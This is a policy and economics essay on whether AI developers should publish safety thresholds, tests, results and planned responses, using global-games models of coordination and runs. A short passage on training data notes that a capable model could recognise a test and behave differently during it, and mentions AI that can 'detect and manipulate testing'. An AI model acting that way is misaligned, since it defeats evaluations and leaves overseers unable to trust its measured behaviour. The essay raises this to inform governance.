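# Should AI safety thresholds and red lines be made public?

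## What can be published and what can be kept private

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards, a delay or a stop. Companies that build the most advanced AI models began publishing such thresholds in 2023. A company can say in advance what it will do when a model becomes dangerous in a given way, even though nobody can predict which model will be the first. Researchers call such rules if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, gives a typical example: if a model proves able to help novices build weapons of mass destruction, the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time.

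Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets out its safety rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One threshold in the policy covers AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. A model that could coach a biology graduate through the practical steps where amateurs normally fail would reach this threshold, while one that only repeats textbook microbiology presumably would not. Anthropic must apply a particular set of protections to any model that reaches it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) records that Anthropic provisionally declared the threshold crossed in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, and kept to that judgement for later models.

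*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain uses of AI and certain behaviours of AI systems. A red line on biological weapons, for example, would require a system to refuse every request for help with them, however the user asks. A developer whose model passes a threshold may still sell it if the safeguards are good enough, but a developer that cannot show beforehand that its system will stay within a red line has to redesign the system.

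Company rules sometimes blur the distinction between thresholds and red lines. OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development at the level it calls Critical until safeguards meet a set standard. This resembles a red line, but it is a threshold with a severe response because development can resume.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out its capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability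 thresholds. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had not published a framework when METR compiled its index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The largest developers therefore already publish frameworks, and California law requires them to, but they still have to decide how much detail to give and about which parts of the framework.

### The four parts of a trigger rule

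A rule of this kind has four parts. The line is the level the rule sets, the test is how the developer measures a model against that level, the reading is how close the model turns out to be, and the response is what the developer then does. For a speed limit, these are the number on the sign, the speed camera, the recorded speed and the fine. Drivers know the number and the fine in advance, but they may not know where the camera is, and only the police and the driver are told the recorded speed.

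Developers publish the line itself most readily. METR reproduces several developers' versions of the weapons threshold. A model crosses OpenAI's if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It crosses Google DeepMind's if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" extra help that adds to expected harm at severe scale. Microsoft sets four levels based on the skill of the person and the novelty of the weapon. These definitions overlap but don't match. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a second, higher line for help to experts, while Google DeepMind publishes no equivalent. When a developer doesn't publish a line, outsiders can't tell whether it has a private one or none at all.

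Developers mostly keep private the tests that decide whether a model has passed a threshold, or at least don't fix them in public beforehand. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide this. In 2024 it replaced prespecified tests with a case-by-case argument that a model is still far enough from the threshold, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance. Outsiders instead get a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The research group Epoch AI examined the biological-risk tests in such reports and found that benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can grade, made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks usually come with sample questions, so a reader can work out what a score means. For the other tests, Epoch AI found too little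 information to tell. By contrast, xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, tied their thresholds to numerical benchmark scores, in xAI's case on public benchmarks. Anyone can check such a rule, but a developer can also train a model to meet it.

Companies differ most in how they disclose assessments of their models against the thresholds. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, most recently its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It may redact passages for legal, trade-secret, public-safety or privacy reasons, but must disclose that each redaction exists. A company can also share an assessment only with officials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic promise to notify a US government body whenever a model needed more than the second of its safeguard tiers. OpenAI has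 announced assessments early. In June 2025, its head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biology (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared only a day after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

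That phrase, "cannot rule out", is typical. Developers rarely report a reading as a number with a margin of error. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic (2026) also called its assessments of whether its models could automate AI research "more subjective than we would like". A published reading is therefore usually a judgement, and its value depends on how much of the test the developer publishes with it.

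A company can publish an outline of its response to a threshold and keep the details private. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic lists filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for vetted users, payments to people who report ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model. It does not publish the filters' settings, and it has described its security controls only in general terms to avoid weakening them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a scale for what a company might show outside testers. The lowest level is a bare list of safeguards, the middle level includes the filters' error rates and the points at which they intervene, and the highest level includes the filters' inner workings and training data. Testers could also examine the sensitive items under supervision, for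 a limited time, without taking anything away.

Whether to make thresholds public is at least four questions, because the threshold, the test for it, the test result and the planned response can each be published or kept private. Almost any combination is possible. For example, a developer can publish the threshold and an outline of the response, show the test to evaluators, and send the result to a regulator.

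### The audiences

The public is the widest audience and includes customers, investors, journalists and people who would misuse a model. A company that publishes information also shares it with its rivals, and some commitments depend on rivals disclosing information too. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until its safeguards match those of its competitors, but only if it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have contained the risk. It separately promises to delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. Such competitor-contingent commitments bind a developer only if its rivals do likewise or are far behind. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

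Companies can show regulators and outside evaluators information that they withhold from the public. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer sees the Risk Report with almost no redactions and then publishes an opinion, including on whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Anthropic must arrange this review only when a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits something important, or when a trust that helps oversee the company requests it. At least 200 employees also see the full text and could object.

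Developers train AI models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a published document may end up in the next model's training data. This matters a lot for tests, though probably little for red lines. As *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes, the more of a benchmark's prompts and methods are public, the harder it is to establish that a model did not train on them. A high score on a safety test may then show only that the model was trained on the questions. A capable model could also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and Anthropic's policy already takes into account the possibility of AI that can increasingly "detect and manipulate testing".

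### The case for publishing

Most arguments for disclosure start with accountability, because outsiders cannot say that a company broke a rule they don't know. But publishing a red line does little for accountability on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of twelve published frameworks, found commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would have scored 54%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the documents were fuller by July 2026, but some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Anterola and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in testing, since companies often rely on internal tests and third parties therefore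 cannot verify that a threshold has been crossed.

When results are public, outsiders can at least compare companies. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level, while Anthropic's had no threshold for hacking and required nothing. Without published thresholds and test results, nobody outside the two companies could have noticed the mismatch.

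One argument for publishing thresholds is that it helps developers coordinate. Safeguards take money and time, and a developer will adopt them more willingly if it can see others doing the same. Google DeepMind has written that its framework protects society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts a weaker or less checkable trigger, the others come under pressure to match it. They propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring. A company can hardly match a rival's rule without seeing it, but whether it does so after seeing the rule depends on what else it learns at the same time, above all how far ahead the rival is.

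A public promise may also be more credible than a private one, because breaking it is embarrassing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research institute GovAI, argues that Anthropic's former commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind raised the reputational stakes of releasing an under-protected model. Yet Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would really pause, and the reputational stakes did not stop it from dropping the commitment in February 2026.

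### The case for withholding

Gaming a threshold means meeting the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. The crude way is to train on the test. A subtler way is to interpret the results so that the threshold doesn't count as crossed. As Williams and Freund explain, part of Anthropic's own case for rewriting its policy was that crossing a threshold brought very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare one crossed. A secret threshold with the same consequences would create the same temptation, so this is more an argument against attaching such heavy consequences than against publication. Publication does add to the problem, because the company has to make any admission in front of an audience and its lawyers can argue over the exact wording. But a company can move a secret threshold without anyone noticing.

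Disclosure can help rivals and attackers directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a transparency-security trade-off, in which openness makes accountability and collaboration possible while secrecy protects against people who would exploit what they learn. The risk depends on what is published. A terrorist learns nothing from "We act when a model could help a biology graduate build a weapon," but might learn a good deal from the exact setting at which a filter blocks a question about pathogens. Competitors can learn from detailed capability measurements what is now possible and roughly who has done it.

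Publication could also cause panic. A worrying report can make even a sound bank fail, because each depositor rushes to withdraw before the others do. An announcement that a model is about to cross a red line could in principle set off a similar rush among developers, with each hurrying to finish its own model before a rival gets ahead or a regulator steps in. This concern applies much more to publishing how close a model is to a red line than to publishing the line itself, and it depends on what each company expects the others to do with the news.

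Companies complain most openly that public thresholds are too rigid. Anthropic says that listing specific controls for future levels of ability proved "overly rigid", and Microsoft defends describing thresholds in words rather than numbers as more flexible while the science is young. They have a point. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, on a literal reading, many existing models already crossed its published threshold for novel weapons, though it thought the wording was a poor guide to the danger. It changed the wording the next month. A company with a badly worded public threshold must either follow it pointlessly or back away from it publicly. If the threshold were private, the company could correct it without public notice, but it could also hide a self-serving change.

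### Racing, gaming and durability

These arguments favor publishing some parts of the rule and withholding others, so a proposal to publish something must be judged by three tests. The first is racing, or whether developers would hurry or skimp on safety because of what they learn about one another. The second is gaming, or whether disclosure would make the rule easier to satisfy on paper. The third is durability, or whether the commitment would still hold once it became difficult to keep.

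A disclosure can be safe in one respect and risky in another. If a company published all the questions in a bioweapons test, rivals would learn little about who is ahead, but the test would start to lose its value as soon as the questions entered training data. Publishing a result after the test is over doesn't reveal the questions, but competitors may learn from it that the leader is closer than they thought. The greatest risk with a public promise to stop at a red line is that it won't last, since the company would have to keep it just when stopping would set it back most against competitors.

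## How global games explain coordination and runs

Whether a company keeps a promise to stop depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. If it expects them to hold back too, it loses little by stopping, but if it expects them to race, stopping may ruin it. Depositors in a shaky bank and speculators watching a weak currency face a similar choice. Economists study such choices with global games, which are coordination games in which each player has a slightly different, noisy view of the underlying conditions. Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) worked out the theory for two players. Morris and Shin's *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998) applied it to currency crises, and Baker, Eltokhy and Guo's *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) fitted a version of it to data on coups. Laboratory experiments have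 given the theory only limited support, so it is a better guide to how disclosure could work than to what will happen. It is useful here mainly because it separates what developers know from what they know about each other's knowledge, and a public announcement changes both.

### Holding back or racing

Suppose many AI developers share an understanding that none of them will pass a certain capability threshold until safeguards are ready. Each decides, at the same moment and without talking to the others, whether to hold back or race. The strength of the understanding, θ (theta), is the smallest share of developers that would have to race to break it. If θ is 0.6, the understanding survives when 59% of them race and collapses when 60% do.

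A developer that races loses c, a number between 0 and 1 that covers the computing bill, the bad publicity and any penalty. If restraint collapses, it also gains 1, because it is ahead of the developers that waited. The payoff from racing is therefore 1 − c if restraint collapses and −c if it survives, while the payoff from holding back is 0. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) uses these payoffs for an attack on any status quo, such as a currency peg or a bank. The 0 is only a reference point. A collapse could be terrible for everyone, including the developers that raced, and each of them might still prefer to have raced, given that it happened.

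Racing is a strategic complement in this game, which means it becomes more attractive as more of the other players race. Real developers may not be in such a game, since a company might gain most by racing while everyone else waits. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two AI firms choosing how fast to develop, finds that both racing and mutual restraint can be equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard. In an equilibrium, neither firm would do better by changing only its own choice.

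Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If θ is zero or less, restraint collapses even if nobody races, so everybody races. If θ is above 1, restraint survives even if everybody races, so nobody does. In between, whichever outcome everyone expects is the one that happens. With θ at 0.6 and c at 0.5, for example, a developer gains 0.5 by racing if all the others race, but loses 0.5 by racing alone.

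A theory with two possible outcomes doesn't explain the timing of a crisis. Morris and Shin point out that the European exchange-rate system had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. Speculators could have broken either of them earlier.

### What private information does

Now suppose nobody knows θ exactly. Each developer gets a private signal x, which equals θ plus its own error. The errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and nobody has any other information about θ. In equilibrium, each developer races if its signal is below some cut-off x* and otherwise holds back. Restraint then collapses if its strength is at or below a second cut-off, θ*, and survives otherwise.

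Two conditions determine the cut-offs, as Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, set out for currency traders. One is indifference. A developer whose signal is exactly x* must do equally well by racing or waiting, so the probability it gives to a collapse must equal the cost of racing. Writing Φ(u) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, this is

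Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c

The other is critical mass. When restraint has exactly the strength θ*, the share of developers that race must be just enough to break it. That share is the proportion whose signals fall below x*:

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

The bell curve is symmetric, so the left side of the critical-mass condition must equal 1 − c. Therefore θ* = 1 − c.

When c, the payoff a developer gives up by racing, is 0.5, restraint survives if it would take more than half of the developers to break it. If c is 0.8, the cut-off falls to 0.2, and only very weak restraint collapses. The cut-off does not depend on the standard deviation σ, so it is the same whether the signals are poor or excellent. The two self-fulfilling outcomes return only if the signals have no error at all.

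Carlsson and van Damme's two-player example, which Morris and Shin (2000) work through in *Global Games*, shows why such a small doubt matters so much. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Racing yields 0, and holding back yields θ if the other also holds back but θ − 1 if the other races. A developer whose signal of θ is below 0 races whatever it expects its rival to do. One whose signal is just above 0 sees a nearly even chance that its rival's signal is below 0, so its expected payoff from holding back is negative and it races too. That makes holding back too risky for a developer with a slightly higher signal, and so on up. If the signals' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, these steps rule out holding back for signals below about 0.15, then 0.25, then 0.31, and eventually 0.5. The same argument works downwards from signals above 1, where developers always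 hold back. Both developers therefore race when their signals are below 0.5 and hold back when they are above it. Mutual restraint would give both a higher payoff than racing at any θ above 0, so they lose out by racing when θ is between 0 and 0.5.

Morris and Shin's currency paper describes the same thing in terms of layers of knowledge. If no signal is ever wrong by more than 0.01 and a developer's own signal is 0.2, the developer knows that θ is above 0. It also knows that all the others know this, because their signals can differ from its own by at most 0.02. Each further layer of "everyone knows that everyone knows" lowers the minimum value of θ that can be guaranteed by another 0.02, and the claim fails at the eleventh layer. Every developer can therefore be quite sure that restraint is viable without this being common knowledge.

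A developer can reach the right answer without reasoning through eleven layers. At the cut-off, it cannot tell whether its signal is high or low compared with the others', so it may as well treat every share of racers, from none to all, as equally likely. Restraint of strength θ then collapses with probability 1 − θ, and racing is worthwhile if that probability exceeds c, which again gives a cut-off of 1 − c.

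### Adding a public signal

Suppose that every developer also sees a public signal z, such as a published test result, and knows that the others see it. It equals θ plus a single error that is the same for everyone. The precision of a signal is one divided by its variance; call it α_x for the private signals and α_z for the public one. A developer's best estimate of θ is now an average of its two signals, weighted by precision:

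(α_x x + α_z z)/(α_x + α_z)

This estimate has precision α_x + α_z, so the indifference condition becomes

Φ(√(α_x + α_z) × [θ* − (α_x x* + α_z z)/(α_x + α_z)]) = c

The critical-mass condition stays the same, because the private signals are as spread out as before. Rearranged, it gives x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√α_x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Putting this into the indifference condition leaves one equation for the strength at which restraint collapses:

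(α_z/√α_x)(θ* − z) − Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(1 + α_z/α_x) × Φ⁻¹(c)

Angeletos and Werning derive the same equation with the signs reversed. If the public signal carries no information (α_z = 0), the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − c. When c is 0.5, the right side of the full equation is zero, which makes solutions easy to check. For example, when both precisions are 1 and the public signal is 0.3, θ* is 0.629, since 0.629 − 0.3 = 0.329 and Φ⁻¹(0.629) is also 0.329. The table gives solutions for several cases with c at 0.5.

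| Private precision α_x | Public precision α_z | Public signal z | Restraint collapses at or below θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | no public signal | none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 (bad news) | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 (bad news) | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 (good news) | 0.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.7 (good news) | 0.125 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.5 (middling news) | 0.014, 0.5 or 0.986 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.3 (bad news) | 0.999 |

If the true strength of restraint is 0.6, private signals have precision 1, and there is no public news, about 46% of developers race, which isn't enough to break restraint. A public report that puts the strength at 0.3 raises the share to about 64%, and restraint collapses. When the private signals and the report both have precision 4, the same report raises the share from 42% to 96%. In both cases, restraint would have survived without the mistaken report. Errors in private signals largely cancel out across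 many developers because some are too pessimistic and others too optimistic, whereas an error in a public report moves everyone in the same direction.

Public news has this effect because each developer also considers how the others will react to it. When the public and private signals both have a precision of 4, a public signal of 0.5 leaves the private cut-off x* at 0.5. If the public signal drops to 0.3, a developer that cared only about its content would require a private signal of 0.7 before holding back, since the two would then average 0.5. In equilibrium it requires 1.45. A developer with a private signal of 1.4 therefore races because the others have read the same report, even though it has evidence of its own that restraint would survive if everyone raced. Morris and Shin call the ratio of the full effect to the effect of the content alone the publicity multiplier, which is nearly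 five in this example.

Advertising offers some evidence that the effect is real. Morris and Shin's survey cites a study by Michael Chwe of the Super Bowl, the American football final, where advertising is unusually expensive per viewer. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay this premium tend to sell things that people value more when others buy them too, such as a type of computer or a brand of beer. These sellers benefit when viewers know that millions of others saw the same advertisement, whereas a battery maker does not.

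Good news protects restraint as much as bad news harms it. With both precisions at 4, a public signal of 0.7 lowers the collapse point from 0.5 to 0.125, so restraint survives even if just over an eighth of the developers would be enough to break it. Morris and Shin's currency paper therefore recommends prominent public announcements to calm a market, ideally in a setting like a town hall meeting, where everyone can see that everyone else has heard. It argues that the $40 billion American rescue package for the peso worked more because of its publicity than its size. The model gives no general reason to prefer secrecy, but it suggests that always publishing test results will sometimes preserve restraint and sometimes end it.

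### When public news is too precise

The equation can have more than one solution. As θ* increases, the first term on the left grows at the constant rate α_z/√α_x. The subtracted term, Φ⁻¹(θ*), grows most slowly at θ* = 0.5, where its rate is √(2π), or about 2.51. If α_z/√α_x is no larger than that, the left side always decreases as θ* increases, so there is exactly one solution for any public signal. If the ratio is larger, some public signals give three solutions.

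With α_z at 9 and α_x at 4, the ratio is 4.5, and a public signal of 0.5 allows three collapse points, at about 0.014, 0.5 and 0.986. At the highest, a developer holds back only if its private signal is above about 2.1, so nearly everyone races. At the lowest, only developers with private signals below about −1.1 race. The middle point is unstable because a slight shift in expectations moves developers towards one of the others. Restraint of almost any strength between 0 and 1 can therefore survive or collapse depending on what developers expect, much as it could when θ was common knowledge.

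At these precisions, there are three solutions when the public signal is between about 0.38 and 0.62, and only one otherwise. With a signal of 0.3, for example, the only solution is a bad one, in which restraint collapses at any strength up to 0.999.

Better private information can restore a single outcome, but it has to improve much faster than public information. Because of the square root, private precision must quadruple to keep the ratio the same when public precision doubles. With a public signal of precision 9, private signals need a precision of about 13 to guarantee a single outcome. If the two are equally precise and improve together, the guarantee disappears once both pass about 6.3. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds that sufficiently different initial beliefs among players also lead to a unique equilibrium, and AI companies may disagree enough about the dangers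 for this to matter.

### Which part of a trigger rule is the public signal

Of the four parts of a trigger rule, the reading acts most like z, because it is fresh, uncertain news that reaches every developer at once. If a leading company announces that its new model may have crossed a threshold, its rivals learn how far ahead it is and that its promises will soon be harder to keep. They will wonder whether the leader will keep those promises and whether the other rivals will wait to find out. This is news about θ, and it can be good or bad. A reading that shows the leader is further from the line than people feared should strengthen restraint.

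Publishing the line, by contrast, gives little information about whether restraint will hold in a particular month, because a company sets the line before anyone knows which model will reach it. A published line and response mostly change the other quantities in the game. If the response includes a penalty for racing, c goes up; raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the collapse point from 0.5 to 0.4 when signals are private. A line that many developers share might also raise θ, because each can see who has broken it. Changing the line does give new information, however. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, its rivals learned something about how much restraint they could expect from others.

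The line and the test also affect how precisely developers can interpret a later result. They will all draw much the same conclusion from it if both are public and exact, but each will interpret it in its own way if they are vague. Morris and Shin treat news of this kind as a set of slightly different private signals. A statement in a system card that a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is public, but in their model it is partly private information. Vagueness still isn't safe, because *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) finds that when players are very unsure how good their information is, a small change in a public signal can move the cut-off a long way.

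A company also cannot eliminate public signals by keeping its readings secret, because developers watch one another's product releases, hiring and data centres. Angeletos and Werning study a version of the game in which nobody publishes anything but everyone sees a noisy indication of how many others are attacking. Better-informed players act more closely in line with the facts, so their behaviour reveals more about those facts, and the precision of the public indication rises in proportion to that of the private signals. The ratio α_z/√α_x therefore grows as private information improves, and accurate private signals bring back the self-fulfilling outcomes that they ruled out in the earlier version. The same happens, even faster, when the players watch a market price. A fair test of publishing a reading would therefore compare it with the rumours and guesswork that people would otherwise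 rely on.

### One large developer

In the model so far, every developer is too small to affect the outcome alone. But frontier AI has a handful of large developers, and one of them may be well ahead. Corsetti and colleagues add one large trader, like George Soros in the 1990s, to the currency game. This trader controls a share λ (lambda) of the total capacity to attack, and many small traders control the rest.

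The large player makes a crisis more likely, mainly because the small ones become more aggressive. The size of this effect depends on how accurate the large player's signals are relative to the others'. If everyone has accurate private signals but the large developer's are far better than the rest, the collapse point rises from 1 − c to 1 − c + λc. For a developer with 40% of the capacity (λ = 0.4) and c at 0.5, it rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the developer's signals are far worse than the others', the collapse point stays at 0.5. Making a fairly small player slightly larger can reduce the danger a little, but when signals are accurate, restraint is never safer with a large player than without one.

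The effect is much bigger when the large player moves first and the others can see its move. If the large player is far better informed, the others ignore their own signals and copy it, whatever its size. Restraint of any strength up to 1 then collapses if the large player races, and restraint of any strength above 0 survives if it holds back. If the large player is far worse informed, its move reveals nothing about θ but still removes the others' doubt about what it will do. With the same 40% share, the collapse point is then 0.7 if it races and 0.3 if it holds back.

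A leading AI company probably resembles the well-informed trader, since it has tested a model that nobody else has seen. Its visible actions after reaching a threshold could therefore matter more than the test result it publishes. An alarming result followed by a real delay might persuade other companies to wait, while the same result followed by a release a week later would probably persuade them to go ahead.

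All this assumes that the large player wants restraint to collapse. Corsetti and colleagues point out that a large investor with money tied up in the country might prefer the currency to survive, which would make an attack less likely. A leading developer could likewise prefer restraint to last if it protects the developer's lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly argued in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. But a call for restraint is weaker than the first move in the model, because a company that holds back today can race next month. In the model, traders who have attacked cannot reverse their position, and a trader who passes up the first move has no reason to attack later.

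Some developers may race regardless of what they hear. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) includes such committed attackers in a model with the same payoffs. If they make up a fifth of developers and c is 0.5, the collapse point rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The committed fifth race, and the others also become more willing to join them. This is a problem for any scheme of restraint that leaves out a few determined companies, even if the rest are sincere.

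### Few players, repeated moves and talk

The reasoning still largely holds when there are few developers. In Morris and Shin's extension of the two-player game to more players, the cut-off is 0.5 for any number of players. In *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) prove that a single outcome survives with any number of players and actions once the noise is small enough, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the noise. The formula 1 − c is therefore only a rough guide for a few unequal companies.

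Luck also matters more when there are few developers. In the earlier example, restraint had strength 0.6 and each developer had a 46% chance of racing, so a large group was certain to fall short of the 60% needed. With only five developers of equal size and the same 46% chance, three or more will race about 43% of the time, and one company's misjudgement can decide the outcome.

The model also assumes that players decide only once and at the same time, whereas AI developers decide again with every AI system they build and can respond to what the others did last time. Morris and Shin note that repeated play and other institutions often let players do better than the one-off game predicts. A developer that expects to need its rivals' cooperation next year has a reason to hold back today, which the payoffs above don't include.

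Morris and Shin's survey considers a version of the two-player game in which developers can first announce their private signals, and the announcements don't directly affect payoffs. If each developer benefits from the other's restraint only when it is also holding back, both can report truthfully and hold back whenever that is best for both. But a developer that plans to race usually benefits if its rival waits, so it has a reason to report signals that encourage restraint whatever it has seen. Truthful announcements then cannot be an equilibrium, though messages may still be partly informative. To learn more, rivals would need signals that they or someone they trust can check.

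## When a public signal does harm and when partial disclosure is better

Tests of dangerous abilities are rough, so a signal that rivals can check may still be inaccurate, and an error in a public signal misleads every developer at once. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows when such errors make a public announcement worse than silence. Morris and Shin had central banks in mind, and economists have argued about the result ever since.

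### Why people give public news too much weight

Suppose many developers each choose how strict to make the safeguards on a new kind of model. The right level depends on how dangerous the models are, which nobody knows exactly. A developer loses by missing that level and by being further than average from the others' choices, perhaps because a much stricter company drives customers away and a much laxer one attracts blame. The weight on matching the others is r, a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on getting the level right is 1 − r. Morris and Shin assume that whatever one developer gains by matching, the others lose, as when customers leave a strict company for a lax one. Matching therefore brings the group no net gain, and social welfare depends only on how far the choices are from the right level.

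Each developer has a private signal x of the right level, with precision β, and everyone sees a public signal y, with precision α. A developer that cared only about accuracy would again choose the precision-weighted average, (αy + βx)/(α + β). In equilibrium it chooses

a = [αy + β(1 − r)x]/[α + β(1 − r)]

which means that it counts its own evidence for less than it is worth, by the factor 1 − r.

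This isn't a mistake. Suppose the two signals are equally precise, the public one is 0.4, and a developer's private one is 0.8. The developer's best estimate of the right level is 0.6. But the other developers have also seen the public signal, so it expects their estimates to average only 0.5, and it expects them to think that one another's estimates average 0.45. Each further layer of guessing is closer to the public signal. With r at 0.75, the developer chooses 0.48.

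The expected loss to society, measured as the average squared distance from the right level, is

(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))²

When r = 0.75 and β = 16, the loss is 1/16, or 0.0625, with no public signal (α = 0). It rises to 2/25, or 0.08, with a weak signal (α = 1) and falls to 17/400, or 0.0425, with a strong one (α = 16). A vague announcement can therefore be worse than silence, and a precise one better than both. The weak signal does harm because developers give it 20% of the weight when its precision justifies about 6%. If they weighted it in proportion to its precision, the loss would be 0.059, slightly lower than with no signal.

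This favours exact wording over vague wording, but only where the underlying test is accurate. If a test predicts real danger badly, its score is a weak signal even when reported to one decimal place, and that precision may encourage everyone to rely on it. A statement that a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability could be a more honest report of the same evidence. It could also do the damage in the example if rivals set aside better evidence of their own.

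Morris and Shin also mention that when people rely on a public signal, their own information becomes less useful to them, so they have less reason to gather it. A developer that expects the whole industry to follow one evaluator's published verdict might well cut back its own testing. One remedy is to publish less often and more accurately. Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because the noise in the monthly ones was unsettling financial markets. An AI company could similarly repeat a surprising test before announcing the result, although the delay would be harmful if the first result was right.

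### How inaccurate the signal has to be

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the original article's model but disputed its lesson. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is at most one eighth, when r is 0.75. In the example, the loss is greatest at α = 2, and every improvement beyond that helps. If r is one half or less, so that people care at least as much about being right as about matching, every improvement helps. Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank, with all its economists, would have information eight times as noisy as a single trader's.

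Making an existing announcement slightly more precise helps once its precision exceeds one eighth of the private precision. The threshold for making an announcement at all is higher, because α must exceed β(2r − 1), which in the example is half the private precision, or 8. If the announcement's precision is between 2 and 8, making it more accurate would help, but making no announcement would help more. Svensson replies that complete silence is never possible because some public information always exists, which lowers the threshold again. Some public information also exists among AI developers.

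In their 2006 reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both of Svensson's conclusions but noted that the bar for publishing can still be high when the wish to match is very strong. At r = 0.95, the public signal must be at least 90% as precise as a private one. They also dropped the assumption that everyone's errors are independent. In their example, all the private signals partly share one error, such as a mistaken conventional wisdom. The authority has one piece of evidence containing that error and another that is independent. Combining them gives a public signal twice as precise as the independent evidence alone. But if r is 0.5 and the authority's evidence contains the shared error at full strength, publishing the combination produces a loss of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for publishing only the independent evidence. Svensson thought it more sensible to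 assume that the authority's evidence contains only half as much of the shared error, which makes publishing the combination clearly better.

The version with a shared error may fit AI better than the original. Developers judge danger partly with the same public benchmarks, so if those benchmarks understate it, their private assessments will all be too low. An evaluator that includes those benchmarks in its average repeats the error and gives it official backing. A laboratory trial that doesn't use them might be more useful to publish, even if it is less accurate. Svensson's point about superior information applies only partly to AI, because a company knows far more than its rivals about its own unreleased model, but not necessarily about how much harm such a model would do.

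### Whether society gains when everyone does the same

Morris and Shin's result assumes that society gains nothing when people match each other's choices. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) compare how strongly people want to align their choices with how strongly society would want them to. More precise public information can do harm when people want to align too much, but it helps when they want to align too little. Their example of the second case is investment in a new industry where each investor's profit grows with total investment. Investors react sharply to public news and total investment fluctuates, but they still coordinate less than would be ideal, so more precise public information always makes them better off.

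A shared capability threshold or measurement method probably resembles the investment case, because each becomes more useful as more developers adopt it. This is a reason to publish the threshold and the planned response in exact terms. Copying a rival's weak safeguards, however, benefits only the developer that copies them.

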